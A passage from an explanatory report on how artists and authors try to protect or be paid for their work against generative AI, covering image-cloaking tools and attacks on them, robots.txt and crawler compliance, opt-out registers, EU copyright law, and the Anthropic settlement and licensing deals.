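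The Glaze team published a reply and an updated version, 2.1. The team agreed that the most effective technique significantly affected version 1 and had some effect on version 2.0. They also argued that removing the cloak destroys part of the original picture, especially in faces and textured work, but later acknowledged that the critics' own code produced better images than the team's first attempt to reproduce the method. Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023) had objected to an earlier attack, IMPRESS, in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*, saying it had little success with artists who weren't already famous. In the 2024 results, the newer techniques worked equally well on both groups, which weakens that defence.

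Researchers also disagree about whether artists should use imperfect tools at all. Hönig and colleagues worry that the tools give artists a false sense of security, leading them to post work they would otherwise have kept private. The Glaze team compares its software to antivirus programs and spam filters, which are useful even though attackers sometimes beat them. The comparison holds only for pictures an artist hasn't posted yet. Once a new technique defeats an old version of Glaze, an update can't protect any copies that people have already downloaded.

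Most later tests have found weaknesses in the tools. *GLEAN* (2024) reports promising results against Glaze 2.1, the version meant to fix the earlier problem. In 2025 researchers at Cambridge, the Technical University of Darmstadt and the University of Texas at San Antonio presented *LightShed*, a system that detected Nightshade pictures with 99.98% accuracy and no false alarms on clean ones. The University of Cambridge reported that LightShed also removed the protection effectively, and LightShed's developers say it works on Glaze too. They described their work as a call for better tools, not an attack on the existing ones.

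Such small changes are easy to find because they form regular patterns that software can learn to recognise. Martin, Chan and Ma (2025), in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, found that the changes Glaze and Nightshade make follow the shapes in the picture and are not scattered randomly. Using both tools on one picture made the protection easier to detect, so an artist who combines them for extra safety may be making a scraper's job simpler.

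The newest study suggests that imitators may no longer need special software to get around protection. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary image models weakened six kinds of protection. For imitation of artists, they tested Mist but not Glaze. With Mist intact, Van Gogh was among an automatic test's top three guesses for the style of 1.3% of the imitations, compared with 75% after an ordinary image model had processed the protected pictures.

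Their results also show that an attack that defeats one tool may fail against another. LightShed was effective on Nightshade but did badly against Mist, where people preferred images made from unprotected pictures more than 85% of the time. That comparison used pictures of cats and only 15 participants, so it is weak evidence about working artists. More capable image models were generally better at removing protection, which matters more to an illustrator deciding whether to cloak a portfolio, because the tools face stronger attacks as models improve.

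### Limits that a better cloak wouldn't remove

Even a cloak that nobody could remove would leave older work exposed. Suppose an artist has 400 pictures online and posts 100 cloaked ones in the next year. The 400 unprotected pictures are 20 times as many as an imitator needs. In the makers' test with a quarter of the work cloaked, the imitator trained on the mixture, but a more careful one could use only pictures from before Glaze. The makers acknowledge this problem for established artists but also point out that styles change. More than 81% of the artists they surveyed said theirs had, and half of that group were less worried about someone copying their old work.

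Artists don't control every copy of their work. A publisher posts the unprotected file of a cover it commissioned, bookshops reuse that image, and readers photograph the printed book. These copies matter because an imitator needs few pictures, about 22 per artist in the experiment by Ren and colleagues.

The Glaze team also says its tool does little to protect styles that general models have already learned, such as Van Gogh's or popular anime styles like that of *Genshin Impact*.

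Copyright protects particular works, not the way someone paints or writes, so a new picture in an illustrator's style usually doesn't infringe through its style alone. Some legal scholars think a distinctive combination of choices might qualify for protection, according to Chakrabarty and Dhillon, but artists can't yet rely on that. Copying someone's works to train a model to imitate them is a separate legal question and a stronger basis for a claim.

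A company can block requests to imitate an artist even if its model has learned the artist's style. In March 2025, a new image model in ChatGPT set off a craze for pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. OpenAI then announced that it would block some requests for the styles of living artists, as the University of Cambridge noted in its account of LightShed. Such a block can help artists who didn't keep their work out of training. But users can sometimes get around it by rewording a request, and it doesn't affect models that people fine-tune at home.

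### No measured effect on income

Artists have downloaded Glaze and Nightshade a combined total of almost nine million times, yet no published study appears to have measured whether users earned more or lost fewer clients. Tests of the tools measure how good an imitation looks. Zakuga's lost clients are evidence that lookalike images can replace commissions, but not that the clients would have stayed if no model had trained on her work.

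Comparing artists who cloak their work with those who don't would be misleading, because artists with the most imitators have the most reason to cloak. The web version of Glaze gives out accounts by invitation, so its makers could run a fairer test by inviting a random half of applicants first and comparing both groups' commissions a year later.

Until someone does that, any estimate of the benefit is a guess. In the earlier example, customers who wanted one illustrator's style accounted for £500 of a £10,000 annual loss. If cloaking brought back a fifth of them, it would be worth £100 a year to the illustrator. That might justify a few hours with free software, provided the marks it can leave on flat colours don't put off other clients. Cloaking wouldn't bring back any customers for an illustrator whom nobody is trying to imitate.

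## Blocking crawlers, opting out and posting less

Besides cloaking, which alters a picture before anyone copies it, artists can ask AI companies not to copy their work, have a website block crawlers, or post less. Requests help only if companies obey them, and artists who block crawlers or post less can lose the visitors who bring them work.

The most common way to ask crawlers to stay away from some or all of a website is robots.txt, a small text file in which the site's owner names the crawlers. It was introduced in 1994 to stop crawlers from overloading servers. The file can't keep out a crawler that ignores it.

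### Few artists can use robots.txt

*Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 203 artists who share their work online. Two-thirds considered themselves professionals, and 87% earned money from art. The team, which includes two of the people behind Glaze, recruited through artists' own networks, so the sample probably leans towards people already worried about AI. Even so, 59% had never heard of robots.txt.

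Of those who hadn't, 75% said after reading a short explanation that they would probably use it, although 77% doubted that AI companies would obey it. One artist said that copyright hadn't stopped the companies, so "a polite notice on a website" was unlikely to stop them.

Liu and colleagues then looked at 1,182 artists' websites listed by two American professional organisations. Most artists rent a site from a hosting company, and the host usually decides what the robots.txt file contains.

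| Host | Share of the sites | Can the artist ask AI crawlers to stay away? | Sites that ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squarespace | 20.7% | Yes, with one button | 17% |
| ArtStation | 20.4% | No | None |
| Wix, paid version | 9.3% | Yes, by editing the file | None |
| Adobe Portfolio, free Wix, Weebly and Shopify | 13.1% | No | None |
| Carbonmade | 1.5% | No, but the host asks on everyone's behalf | All |

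Fewer than one in ten sites on these hosts had instructions telling any AI crawler to stay away. ArtStation does make automated visitors pass a CAPTCHA, which gives its artists some protection that the table doesn't show.

The 17% on Squarespace is far below the 75% who said they would use robots.txt. Part of the gap must come from who answered the survey, and part from artists not knowing the button exists. Squarespace told customers who pressed the button that "your site won't be scanned to train AI models", but it only adds ten crawlers to the robots.txt file.

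### Which crawlers obey

Liu and colleagues built two small websites to find out which crawlers comply. One site asked all crawlers to stay away, and the other listed the AI crawlers by name. They recorded every visit from September 2024 to March 2025.

Nine AI crawlers visited the researchers' sites unprompted. Seven, including the main crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon and Apple, read robots.txt and obeyed it. Bytespider, which belongs to TikTok's owner ByteDance, read the file and copied the pages anyway. The ninth, which fetches pages for ChatGPT's users, visited once without reading the file, but obeyed it when the researchers asked ChatGPT to open their sites.

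Smaller operators were much less likely to obey robots.txt. Outside developers offer thousands of apps inside ChatGPT, and some of these apps fetch web pages with the developers' own crawlers. Liu and colleagues found 23 such crawlers, of which 20 never checked robots.txt and only one properly obeyed it.

These results are now almost two years old, and most of the 24 AI crawlers on the researchers' list never visited the test sites. A company that disguised its crawler as an ordinary web browser wouldn't appear in the results.

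Other research suggests that such evasion happens. Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues (2026), in *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in*, review studies which found that crawlers comply less as the rules get stricter, that many rarely check the file, and that some pose as crawlers the site allows. Hutiri and colleagues work for Sony AI, whose parent company owns a lot of music and film, but the studies they cite are by other researchers.

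On this evidence, an illustrator's request would probably keep the largest American companies from copying the illustrator's own website. It would not affect copies on a publisher's or bookshop's site, or pictures that companies had already collected.

### Training crawlers and search crawlers

An artist who blocks every crawler may also disappear from search results. AI companies use differently named crawlers for different jobs, so artists can often block the ones that collect training data and still allow the ones used for search.

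| Name in robots.txt | What the company uses it for | What the artist gives up by refusing it |
|---|---|---|
| GPTBot (OpenAI), ClaudeBot (Anthropic), CCBot (Common Crawl, an archive that many AI developers use) | Collecting training data | A place in future training collections |
| OAI-SearchBot (OpenAI) | Building an index for AI search | Links in that company's AI search results |
| ChatGPT-User (OpenAI) | Opening a page when a user's question calls for it | Mentions in answers that draw on the live page |
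| Googlebot, Applebot | Building an index for ordinary search, and collecting training data | A place in the search engine's results |
| Google-Extended, Applebot-Extended | Nothing, because no crawler has these names; listing them tells Google or Apple not to train on the site | Its place in training, but not in search |

An illustrator who wants clients to find their portfolio but doesn't want companies to train on it would therefore refuse the names in the first and last rows and allow the others. Companies say they don't train directly on pages that their search crawlers collect, but Liu and colleagues note that a site's owner can't check this. Meta used the same crawler names for training and for answering users' questions, so an artist couldn't refuse one use without refusing the other.

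### Turning crawlers away

A website can also refuse to send its pages to a crawler, which works whether or not the crawler's company cooperates. Liu and colleagues estimate that at least 14% of the 10,000 most popular websites blocked two of Anthropic's crawlers this way in October 2024. Only 2% of those sites also named the two crawlers in robots.txt.

Owners who can't set this up themselves can pay or sign up for a service such as Cloudflare, which handles traffic between a website and its visitors and has a one-click option to block AI crawlers. Because the traffic passes through Cloudflare, it can also charge crawlers for access. When Liu and colleagues tested the blocking option, it blocked 17 AI crawlers, but Cloudflare didn't publish the list, so customers couldn't know which ones they had blocked. Only 5.7% of the popular Cloudflare sites the researchers could check had switched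 it on.

This kind of blocking can't separate search from training when one crawler does both. If a site blocks Googlebot, it loses its place in Google's results, so the owner still needs the Google-Extended line in robots.txt and has to trust Google to follow it.

### Opt-out registers

An opt-out register lists works that AI companies shouldn't train on. In 2022 artists set up the website Have I Been Trained, where people could search the images used to train Stable Diffusion for their own pictures and opt them out. Stability AI, the company that released Stable Diffusion, promised to leave those pictures out of later training.

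The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor reported in *Artists can now opt out of generative AI. It's not enough* (2023) that the register had reached 80 million pictures within a few months, about 3.5% of the collection. Individual artists had added only about 40,000 of them, fewer than one in 2,000. Companies such as Shutterstock and ArtStation had added the rest in bulk.

The low number is understandable, because artists had to upload their pictures one at a time and mark each match. Narayanan and Kapoor assumed a minute per picture and $15 an hour for the artist's time, which puts the cost of opting out 100 million pictures at $25 million. An illustrator with 1,000 pictures would spend nearly 17 hours on it. At £15 an hour, that time is worth £250, and opting out would regain the half-penny a year calculated earlier.

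Newer systems take less effort per picture, but there are many of them. Hutiri and colleagues compare ten ways of stating preferences about AI, including three that belong to the original robots.txt system. Some, such as Cloudflare's Content Signals and a draft internet standard called AI Preferences, let an owner refuse training while allowing other uses. Others are rarely used. DeviantArt, a large art-sharing site, proposed a "noai" tag for web pages, and Liu and colleagues found it on 17 of the 10,000 most popular sites. An artist who picks one system can't assume that every company reads it.

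### Legal force in the European Union

The EU's 2019 copyright directive gives opt-outs some legal force. Article 4 lets anyone with lawful access to works copy them for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material, unless the rights holder has expressly reserved that right. For online material, the reservation normally has to be readable by software. If Article 4 covers AI training, a company that trains on a properly opted-out picture can't use Article 4 as a defence.

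The EU's Court of Justice is now considering whether Article 4 covers AI training, in a case the Hungarian publisher Like Company brought against Google over its chatbot Gemini. *CJEU Advocate General Outlines Copyright Limits for AI News Summaries* (McDermott, 2026) calls it the court's first case on generative AI. In November 2026 Maciej Szpunar, an advocate general who advises the court, published his opinion. The court often follows such opinions but doesn't have to, and it hasn't ruled yet.

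According to KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026), Szpunar thinks Article 4 usually permits training on protected works, but not on material from obvious pirate sites. If the court agrees, European artists who don't opt out will generally have no copyright claim when a company trains on pictures they have posted openly. Opting out would therefore matter more in Europe than elsewhere.

The case also shows how hard the right would be to enforce. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) treats the questions about training as inadmissible, partly because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. An illustrator who suspects that a company ignored an opt-out would need the same kind of evidence, which even a news publisher with lawyers didn't have.

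Szpunar was stricter about chatbots that fetch and summarise news articles, which he thinks can fall under a separate right for press publishers. That right doesn't cover an illustrator's portfolio. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, objects that Szpunar's opinion assumes publishers can bargain with Google, though no competition authority has found that they can.

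Rules may put some pressure on AI companies to obey robots.txt. Liu and colleagues describe a draft code of practice for the EU's AI Act that required companies that sign it to do so. They also found that popular websites added more restrictions on AI crawlers after August 2024, about when the Act came into force.

### What blocking cost large news sites

A site that blocks AI crawlers could lose visitors if chatbots then mention it less often. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2026) tested this on news publishers, about three-quarters of which had asked OpenAI not to crawl their sites. The main sample was 30 very large sites, including CNN, the New York Times and the BBC.

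Zhao and Berman used a version of difference-in-differences suited to publishers that blocked at different times, comparing each blocker's change in weekly visits with the change at publishers that hadn't blocked by that week. Within six weeks of blocking, visits had fallen by about 7% relative to the others. Total visits include some by programs, so the researchers repeated the test with records of what American households looked at.

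| Publishers and type of visit | Estimated change in weekly visits | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 30 large news sites, all visits | −7% | −13% to −1% |
| Large news sites, people only | −6% | −14% to +2% |
| Sites ranked 51–100, estimated visits | −3% | −13% to +8% |
| Sites ranked 101–500, estimated visits | +2% | −9% to +14% |

The estimated fall in visits by people is almost as large but could be due to chance. Another method, which builds a weighted comparison group from the other publishers, put it at only 2%. An earlier draft of the paper gave much larger falls of 23% for all visits and 14% for people, so the figure depends heavily on how the researchers measure it. The effect stopped being statistically significant after about 20 weeks.

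Zhao and Berman checked several other explanations. Publishers whose traffic was already dropping weren't more likely to block. When the researchers assigned the blockers random blocking dates, none of 50 tries produced a fall as large as the real one. Of the 24 sites that eventually blocked, 19 changed nothing else in robots.txt at the time, and the other five didn't change their rules for search engines, so the loss didn't come from publishers accidentally hiding from Google.

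The speed of the fall is hard to reconcile with Zhao and Berman's preferred explanation, that chatbots mentioned blocked publishers less and so fewer people thought of visiting them. Blocking a training crawler doesn't remove what a chatbot has already learned about CNN, so it could affect the chatbot's answers only when the company released a newer model. Blocking could quickly change which pages a chatbot fetched live, but Zhao and Berman acknowledge that AI sent publishers few readers before May 2024, when their main data end. Because so few publishers never blocked, something else that happened to the blockers in late 2023 could also have produced a 7% gap.

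### An illustrator's portfolio

The 7% probably doesn't apply to an illustrator's website. CNN had nearly seven billion visits in 2023, many from people with no particular news site in mind. If a chatbot stops naming CNN, some of them may go elsewhere. An illustrator's visitors are more likely to be art directors who saw a book cover, followed a link or got a recommendation. AI companies also need news more than they need portfolios. *KI-Training, Chatbots und Web-Crawling* (Solmecke, 2026), a guide for journalists, describes chatbots as depending on a constant supply of current, fact-checked text.

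The estimated effect of blocking on traffic was slightly positive for smaller publishers, ranked 101 to 500, which also suggests that blocking doesn't harm illustrators. This evidence is weak, though, because those sites are still much larger than any portfolio and traffic estimates for small sites are poor.

Losing even one visit a year to blocking could outweigh the gain. Suppose an illustrator's portfolio gets 2,400 visits a year, which lead to 12 commissions at £500 each. The average visit is then worth £2.50, about 500 times the half-penny that withholding might bring back. If visits fell by 7% and commissions fell in proportion, the illustrator would lose £420 a year.

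An illustrator who blocks only training crawlers takes little risk of such a loss. Blocking search crawlers and those that open pages for users is riskier, and the risk has grown since the study because people now use AI much more to look for things. If a client asks a chatbot for illustrators who draw bats, it can't link to a portfolio that its search couldn't access.

Zhao and Berman suggest that large publishers may accept some loss of traffic to improve their position in licence negotiations. Liu and colleagues found 484 popular sites that had dropped their restrictions on OpenAI's training crawler by October 2024, many of them owned by publishers that had signed deals with OpenAI. An AI company that wants a magazine group's whole archive has a reason to negotiate, but it has little reason to do so for one artist's portfolio.

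### Artists who post less

Artists can post less without anyone's cooperation. In a survey by Liu and colleagues, 83% of artists had done something in response to AI. Most of them used Glaze, but others had posted fewer pictures or smaller versions, or had moved to sites such as Cara, which bans AI images from portfolios.

Three studies measured how artists reacted when a website they used adopted AI. On 11 November 2022 DeviantArt launched an image generator called DreamUp and by default made its members' art available for AI training. It reversed the default two days later, after protests. *Hiding From Generative AI* (Lin, 2024) compared 4,388 digital artists on the site with 559 people who made crafts such as jewellery and dolls, which DreamUp couldn't produce. None of them used AI in their posts.

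The digital artists posted 21% fewer works a month relative to the craft makers. A simpler method gave a fall of 12%, which could be chance. Lin also followed artists with business accounts on Instagram. They posted less on DeviantArt but not measurably less on Instagram, so they seem to have been avoiding DeviantArt rather than making less art. The works they stopped posting on DeviantArt were no better or worse than the rest, judging by likes and comments on Instagram.

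The second study covers a period before image generators were widely known. In August 2020 Unsplash, a site for free photographs, released a set of 25,000 pictures that anyone could use to train commercial AI. Photographers weren't paid and couldn't opt out, though they could delete their pictures. *AI and the Dynamic Supply of Training Data* (Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues, 2024) compares 8,298 contributors whose pictures were in the set with 3,754 whose pictures had qualified but weren't chosen.

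Contributors in the set uploaded about 1.1 fewer pictures a month than they otherwise would have, a fall of about 37%. Those who advertised themselves as available for hire cut their uploads by 1.6 pictures a month, compared with 0.7 for those who didn't. The reaction also grew after Stable Diffusion came out in August 2022. Again, photographers who were also on Instagram didn't post less there. By May 2023, about 4.5% of the accounts in the set were gone, compared with 3.8% of accounts outside it.

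The 37% estimate may be too high, because the affected contributors had been uploading more beforehand, about 3.4 pictures a month against 1.3 in the comparison group. If everyone had cut back by a fifth for some unrelated reason, the affected contributors would have uploaded 0.7 fewer pictures a month and the comparison group 0.3 fewer, which would look like an effect of about 12%. Peukert and colleagues got similar results when they gave less weight to prolific contributors, and the two groups' uploads had followed similar trends before the release, so the difference in starting levels can't easily explain the whole fall.

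The third study, Huang, Fu and Ghose's *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior*, looked at two Chinese art sites that took opposite positions on AI. Graffiti Kingdom banned AI images a few weeks before Lofter launched an AI tool for making profile pictures in March 2023. Lofter said it hadn't trained the tool on members' work, and took it offline two days after the launch. The study found that artists then became less active on Lofter and more active on Graffiti Kingdom.

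Marketing Science Institute's *Adopt AI Too Fast, Lose Your Best Creators* (2026) estimates that the fall on Lofter was more than 15% and lasted at least six months. The rise on Graffiti Kingdom faded after about two months. An earlier version of the study, which Lin cites, had estimated a fall of 40% to 50%. Only 7% of the complaints on Lofter were about how the tool worked, and the rest were about being replaced, poor quality and copyright. Many artists were therefore reacting to what they thought the site's decision meant for their future.

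Not every study finds that artists post less. *Understanding the Impact of AI Generated Content on Social Media* (2024) counted active accounts on Pixiv and reports that artists with old accounts stayed as active as before. Kim and colleagues instead compared illustrators with comic artists there and found a 10% fall in illustrators' uploads. *At the edge of a generative cultural precipice* (2024) found fewer uploads by senior artists in small samples from ArtStation and DeviantArt, but didn't separate the effect of AI from other causes, such as the boom in NFTs, digital tokens that artists sold with their pictures.

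### What posting less does to income

None of these studies measured income. Lin counted posts, likes and comments, Peukert and colleagues counted uploads and deletions on a site where photographers gave pictures away, and Huang and colleagues measured activity. Zhao and Berman counted visits to news sites, which are more closely tied to income because publishers sell advertising, but they had no revenue figures.

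Posting less may well reduce an artist's income. Lin describes how artists on DeviantArt sell commissions, subscriptions, character designs and high-resolution downloads, and how game and animation companies recruit there. The best-known artists can earn tens of thousands of dollars a month. If the illustrator in the earlier example, who has 200 subscribers, posts 21% fewer drawings and new subscriptions fall in proportion, the number of subscribers eventually settles at 158 and monthly income drops from $1,000 to $790.

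The true loss from leaving one site is probably smaller for artists who keep posting on Instagram, since fans can still find them there. Posting fewer but better pictures might cause no loss. But work posted on Instagram is still public and others can copy it, so leaving one site protects very little.

Posting somewhat less doesn't prevent imitation either. The artists in Lin's study posted about 1.4 works a month before DreamUp. After a 21% cut, they would still post about 20 in a year and a half, which is enough for an imitator.

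## Payment for training: licences, settlements and who receives the money

An illustrator who keeps 1,000 pictures out of training regains about half a penny a year because the image generator is slightly weaker. Withholding the pictures can bring in more than that only if an AI company responds by offering to pay. AI companies have paid for some books, pictures and music, but the largest payment so far, $1.5 billion from Anthropic, settled a lawsuit over pirated books. Authors had a claim to that money whether or not they had tried to withhold their work.

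### Anthropic's $1.5 billion

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, downloaded books from the pirate libraries LibGen and Pirate Library Mirror in 2021 and 2022. Three authors sued in 2024 in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. According to the Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*, Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training on books without permission was fair use if the company had acquired them legally, but that pirating books was not. American law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work. With nearly half a million works in the case, the theoretical maximum was about $72 billion, and Anthropic settled before trial.

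The settlement therefore pays for piracy, not for training. The Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) reports that Anthropic denied having used either library to train any model it had released commercially. Authors have the same claim whether or not they blocked crawlers or filled in opt-out forms.

US copyright registration made a big difference to which books qualified for Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. A book qualified only if it had an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent and someone had registered it with the US Copyright Office within set time limits. Anthropic downloaded more than seven million books, according to Faisal (2026) in *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins*, but only 482,460 works made the settlement list. Several Italian publishers were among those who unsuccessfully asked the court to widen the list.

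Some authors missed out on payment because their publishers had never registered their books. In the Authors Guild's *Survey Results Detail Publishers’ Failure to Register Authors’ Copyrights*, authors reported that for 804 of 864 books, publishers had broken a promise to register the copyright. The Guild thinks this rate is so high because authors with a grievance were more likely to respond. Macmillan has offered to compensate its authors. Registration costs less than $100 a book, and for an eligible author it was worth far more than any way of keeping work out of training.

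The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) records that rights holders had claimed 440,490 of the listed works by mid-April. The $1.5 billion settlement comes to about $3,400 for each claimed work, or around $3,140 after lawyers' fees, which the judge cut to about $102 million, and roughly $15 million in administration costs.

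The first instalment, $2,203.56 per work, started going out in the week of 23 November 2026, and Faisal reports that the novelist Courtney Milan has received hers. The rest should follow soon after Anthropic's final deposit, which is due around 19 December, 30 days after the company's stock market listing.

### The publisher's half

Self-published authors, and those whose rights have returned to them, keep the whole award. For most other books, the default is an even split between author and publisher, so a novelist with a publisher will receive about $1,570 in total. Bloomberg's *Authors Detail Plan to Split Share of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Deal* (2025) reports that the even split is optional because nobody could review every contract. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that Bloomsbury has 14,087 titles on the list, worth about $21 million to the publisher, and that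 authors are angry about the half share.

Authors with weaker contracts may get less. Authors Alliance's *The Anthropic Settlement* (2025) explains that many academic authors sign over all their rights, and that those who also receive no royalties, such as contributors to a multi-chapter book, may get nothing while the publisher receives the full payment.

Disputes have delayed some payments. The Authors Guild has heard from authors who claimed a whole award because they believed their rights had reverted, and then found that the publisher had claimed half. In September the Authors Guild (2026) called on publishers to give up their claims on books long out of print. A court-appointed official will settle any disputes that authors and publishers can't resolve.

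Wizards of the Coast, which publishes the game Dungeons & Dragons, owns about 400 of the listed books outright because it hired people to write them. Entangled Text's *Wizards of the Coast passes its Anthropic settlement share* (2026) reports that the company is passing its share to the writers, who had no legal right to it.

### Licences for books

Under a licence, an AI company pays before it uses the work. One of the best documented examples is the deal HarperCollins offered to writers of selected older non-fiction in November 2024. An AI company would pay $5,000 per book for three years' use, split equally between the author and HarperCollins, according to Publishers Weekly's *Agents, Authors Question HarperCollins AI Deal* (2024). Authors had to agree individually, and the publisher would not set the money against their advances. The licence barred the AI system from reproducing more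 than 200 consecutive words or 5% of a book's text.

Arcadia Publishing, which specialises in local history, offered its authors far less. It told them that their contracts already let it license their books for training, but allowed them to opt out. Most of those who took part received $340 per book, and one showed paperwork for $205, according to The Romance Studio's *Arcadia Publishing Strikes Controversial AI Deal, Offers Authors Payment and Opt-Out Option*.

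The academic publisher Wiley refused to offer its authors any choice about licensing their work for AI training. A spokesman quoted by The New Publishing Standard said that asking authors about each deal would support AI companies' claim that licensing can't work on a large scale.

Dutch publishers have built Bookpact.ai, an AI licensing marketplace that requires the author's consent first (Hershberger, 2026, *Dutch Publishers Launch Opt-In AI Licensing Platform*). Publishers list titles and the uses they will allow, and AI companies make offers on individual titles, so an author who agrees might still receive no offers.

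British writers may also be paid through a collective licence that the Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA) designed to cover training, fine-tuning and chatbots that fetch text to answer questions. The licence covers only text, so it won't initially pay illustrators for their pictures. The agency's Serena Dederding told a UK Parliament committee that direct deals tend to be between large AI developers and large publishers or news organisations, which leaves many creators without access to the market.

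The payment per writer would probably be small. If £10 million a year from AI companies reached writers, and ALCS shared it equally among the 31,569 members it paid in September 2026, each would get about £317. ALCS would probably pay more to writers with more published work, so most would get less.

### Pictures, music and web pages

Shutterstock and Adobe both have funds that pay contributors whose pictures they use to train image generators. A contributor's payment depends on how many pictures they supplied and, in Adobe's case, on how often customers had licensed them. Neither fund pays a fixed price per picture.

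Stock libraries are so large that each image earns very little from training. Suppose a library with 500 million images receives $100 million a year for training and passes on 33%, the share artists receive on ordinary sales in the library Goldberg and Lam studied. Each image would earn 6.6 cents a year, and a contributor with 1,000 images would get $66.

In late 2025 the big record labels Universal and Warner settled lawsuits against the music generator Udio and agreed to license their catalogues to it. Warner made a similar deal with Udio's rival Suno. The labels said artists could choose whether to take part, but they did not publish the prices. A musician's share depends on the recording contract. If a label received $10 million for a million recordings, a musician entitled to 20% would get $2 per recording, and the label might keep that money until the musician's advance had been repaid.

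Songwriters usually collect royalties through collecting societies. Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* describes a licence that the Swedish society STIM announced in September 2025 as an early example of a collective licence for AI training, but notes that such licences remain rare in the EU.

Charging crawlers is the only one of these methods that an illustrator could use without a publisher, library or label. Cloudflare's service lets website owners set a price for each page a crawler fetches. If ten AI companies each visited a 100-page portfolio every month and paid one cent a page, the illustrator would earn $120 a year. That is probably optimistic, because a company that doesn't want to pay can skip the portfolio.

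### How the sums compare with income and losses

| Payment | Sum per work | What the creator gets | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic settlement | About $3,140, once | All of it if self-published, usually half with a publisher | First 70% went out from 23 November 2026; disputed works wait |
| HarperCollins licence | $5,000 for three years | $2,500 | Offered in November 2024 |
| Arcadia licence | Total not public | $340 in most cases | Authors have received it |

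In the Authors Guild's survey, full-time American authors earned a median of $10,000 a year from books, and the median for all authors was $2,000. A half share of one settlement award is about 16% of the full-time median and nearly 80% of the median for all authors, but authors receive it only once. Half of the HarperCollins fee comes to about $830 a year for three years.

These sums could cover some authors' losses to AI. Reimers and Waldfogel's figures implied that AI books had taken around 5% of the readers of new human-written ebooks. For the median full-time author, a 5% loss of income would be $500 a year. The settlement would cover about three years of that loss, and the HarperCollins licence would more than cover it while the licence lasted. But 5% is an average, and self-published romance writers may have lost much more. Some authors told NPR that the award was small compared with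 the continuing threat from AI (*Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling*, 2026).

Visual artists' payments look much smaller relative to their losses. In the survey of British illustrators, the typical loss among those who could estimate it was between £2,500 and £5,000 a year. The $66 in the stock-library example would replace only a few per cent of that. Freelance copywriters have also lost a lot of work, but they often have nothing to license because they sign over the copyright to the client. Payments for training go to people who own published works, and many of those who have lost the most work to AI own few or none.

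### Cory Doctorow's objection

Many creators want an exclusive legal right over training, so that companies would need the owner's permission to train on a work. The novelist and campaigner Cory Doctorow argued that this wouldn't help them in his February 2023 Pluralistic essay, *Copyright won't solve creators' Generative AI problem*. He notes that copyright has grown for 40 years and now lasts longer, covers more works and carries heavier damages. Publishers, studios and labels have become more profitable, but he says the share that reaches creators has fallen.

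Doctorow argues that creators' pay depends on their bargaining power. With five big publishers, four big studios and three big labels, most creators have to accept the contract they are offered. If a new right had any value, these companies would add a contract clause taking it. He compares giving creators more copyright to "giving a bullied schoolkid extra lunch money", because the bullies will take that too.

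Doctorow's main precedent is sampling, the reuse of a few seconds of one recording in another. Musicians won the right to charge for samples, and he says the three big labels now make their artists sign it over. He also reports that companies were already asking voice actors to give up a training right that didn't yet exist. He prefers union bargaining, and notes that unionised voice actors had got such clauses removed, sometimes from contracts they had already signed.

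Payments made since then support part of his argument. Arcadia and Wiley used rights that authors had already given them. Some academic authors may get nothing from the settlement, and the writers at Wizards of the Coast depended on the company's generosity. In the 2022 survey of British writers, 32% had signed at least one contract that transferred the whole copyright, so a new transferable right over those works would probably have gone to the buyer.

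But authors with ordinary trade contracts have kept more than he predicted. The Authors Guild argues in *HarperCollins AI Licensing Deal* that such contracts cover publication as a book or in excerpts and leave all other rights, including training, with the author. HarperCollins accepted this by asking permission. The Guild still objected to the even split, because it thinks a publisher that only arranges the licence should take about what an agent would, plus payment for any extra work such as preparing files.

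The Guild's reply works only while contracts keep their present wording. HarperCollins used a one-off addition to each contract, but a publisher could put training rights into the standard contract for the next book, and a first-time novelist would find it hard to refuse. A publisher that expects licence income could also offer a lower advance, and so recover part of the author's share without any clause about AI.

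Collecting societies instead pay creators without going through the publisher. The CLA distributes its income to four member organisations, which represent writers, visual artists, picture rights holders and publishers. ALCS, the organisation for writers, pays them directly, so a publisher can't deduct an unearned advance from the payment. According to The Express Tribune's *With a collective licence, UK authors get a slice* (2025), 81% of writers in an ALCS survey backed a collective licence for AI.

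The law can also stop creators from signing away a payment. Under an EU directive, authors and performers who transfer their rental rights in a film or sound recording keep a right to fair payment that they can't waive. A similar rule for training would meet Doctorow's objection to rights that companies can buy. But it wouldn't let creators refuse to have their work used, so it would be a better fit for those who want money than for those who want to keep their work out of models.

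### What unions have won

The best evidence for union bargaining comes from Hollywood. The Writers Guild of America went on strike for 148 days in 2023. Its contract with the studios barred them from using AI-generated text to reduce a writer's credit or pay, and from requiring writers to use AI. Studios also had to disclose when material they gave a writer was AI-generated. That year's actors' contract required consent and payment for digital copies of performers.

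Neither of those contracts paid members for training. The Writers Guild only reserved its right to argue that training on its members' scripts was unlawful. Its contract protects people who have been hired but can't make a studio hire anyone when production is shrinking.

Most illustrators and novelists couldn't copy this model. Screenwriters are legally employees, so American law protects their right to bargain together. Self-employed illustrators who agreed on a minimum fee could be accused of price-fixing. The EU relaxed its competition rules in 2022 for some self-employed people who work alone, mainly those in a similar position to employees. Doctorow acknowledges that most creators have no union and would find it much harder to get bad clauses removed.

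### Market dilution in *Kadrey v. Meta*

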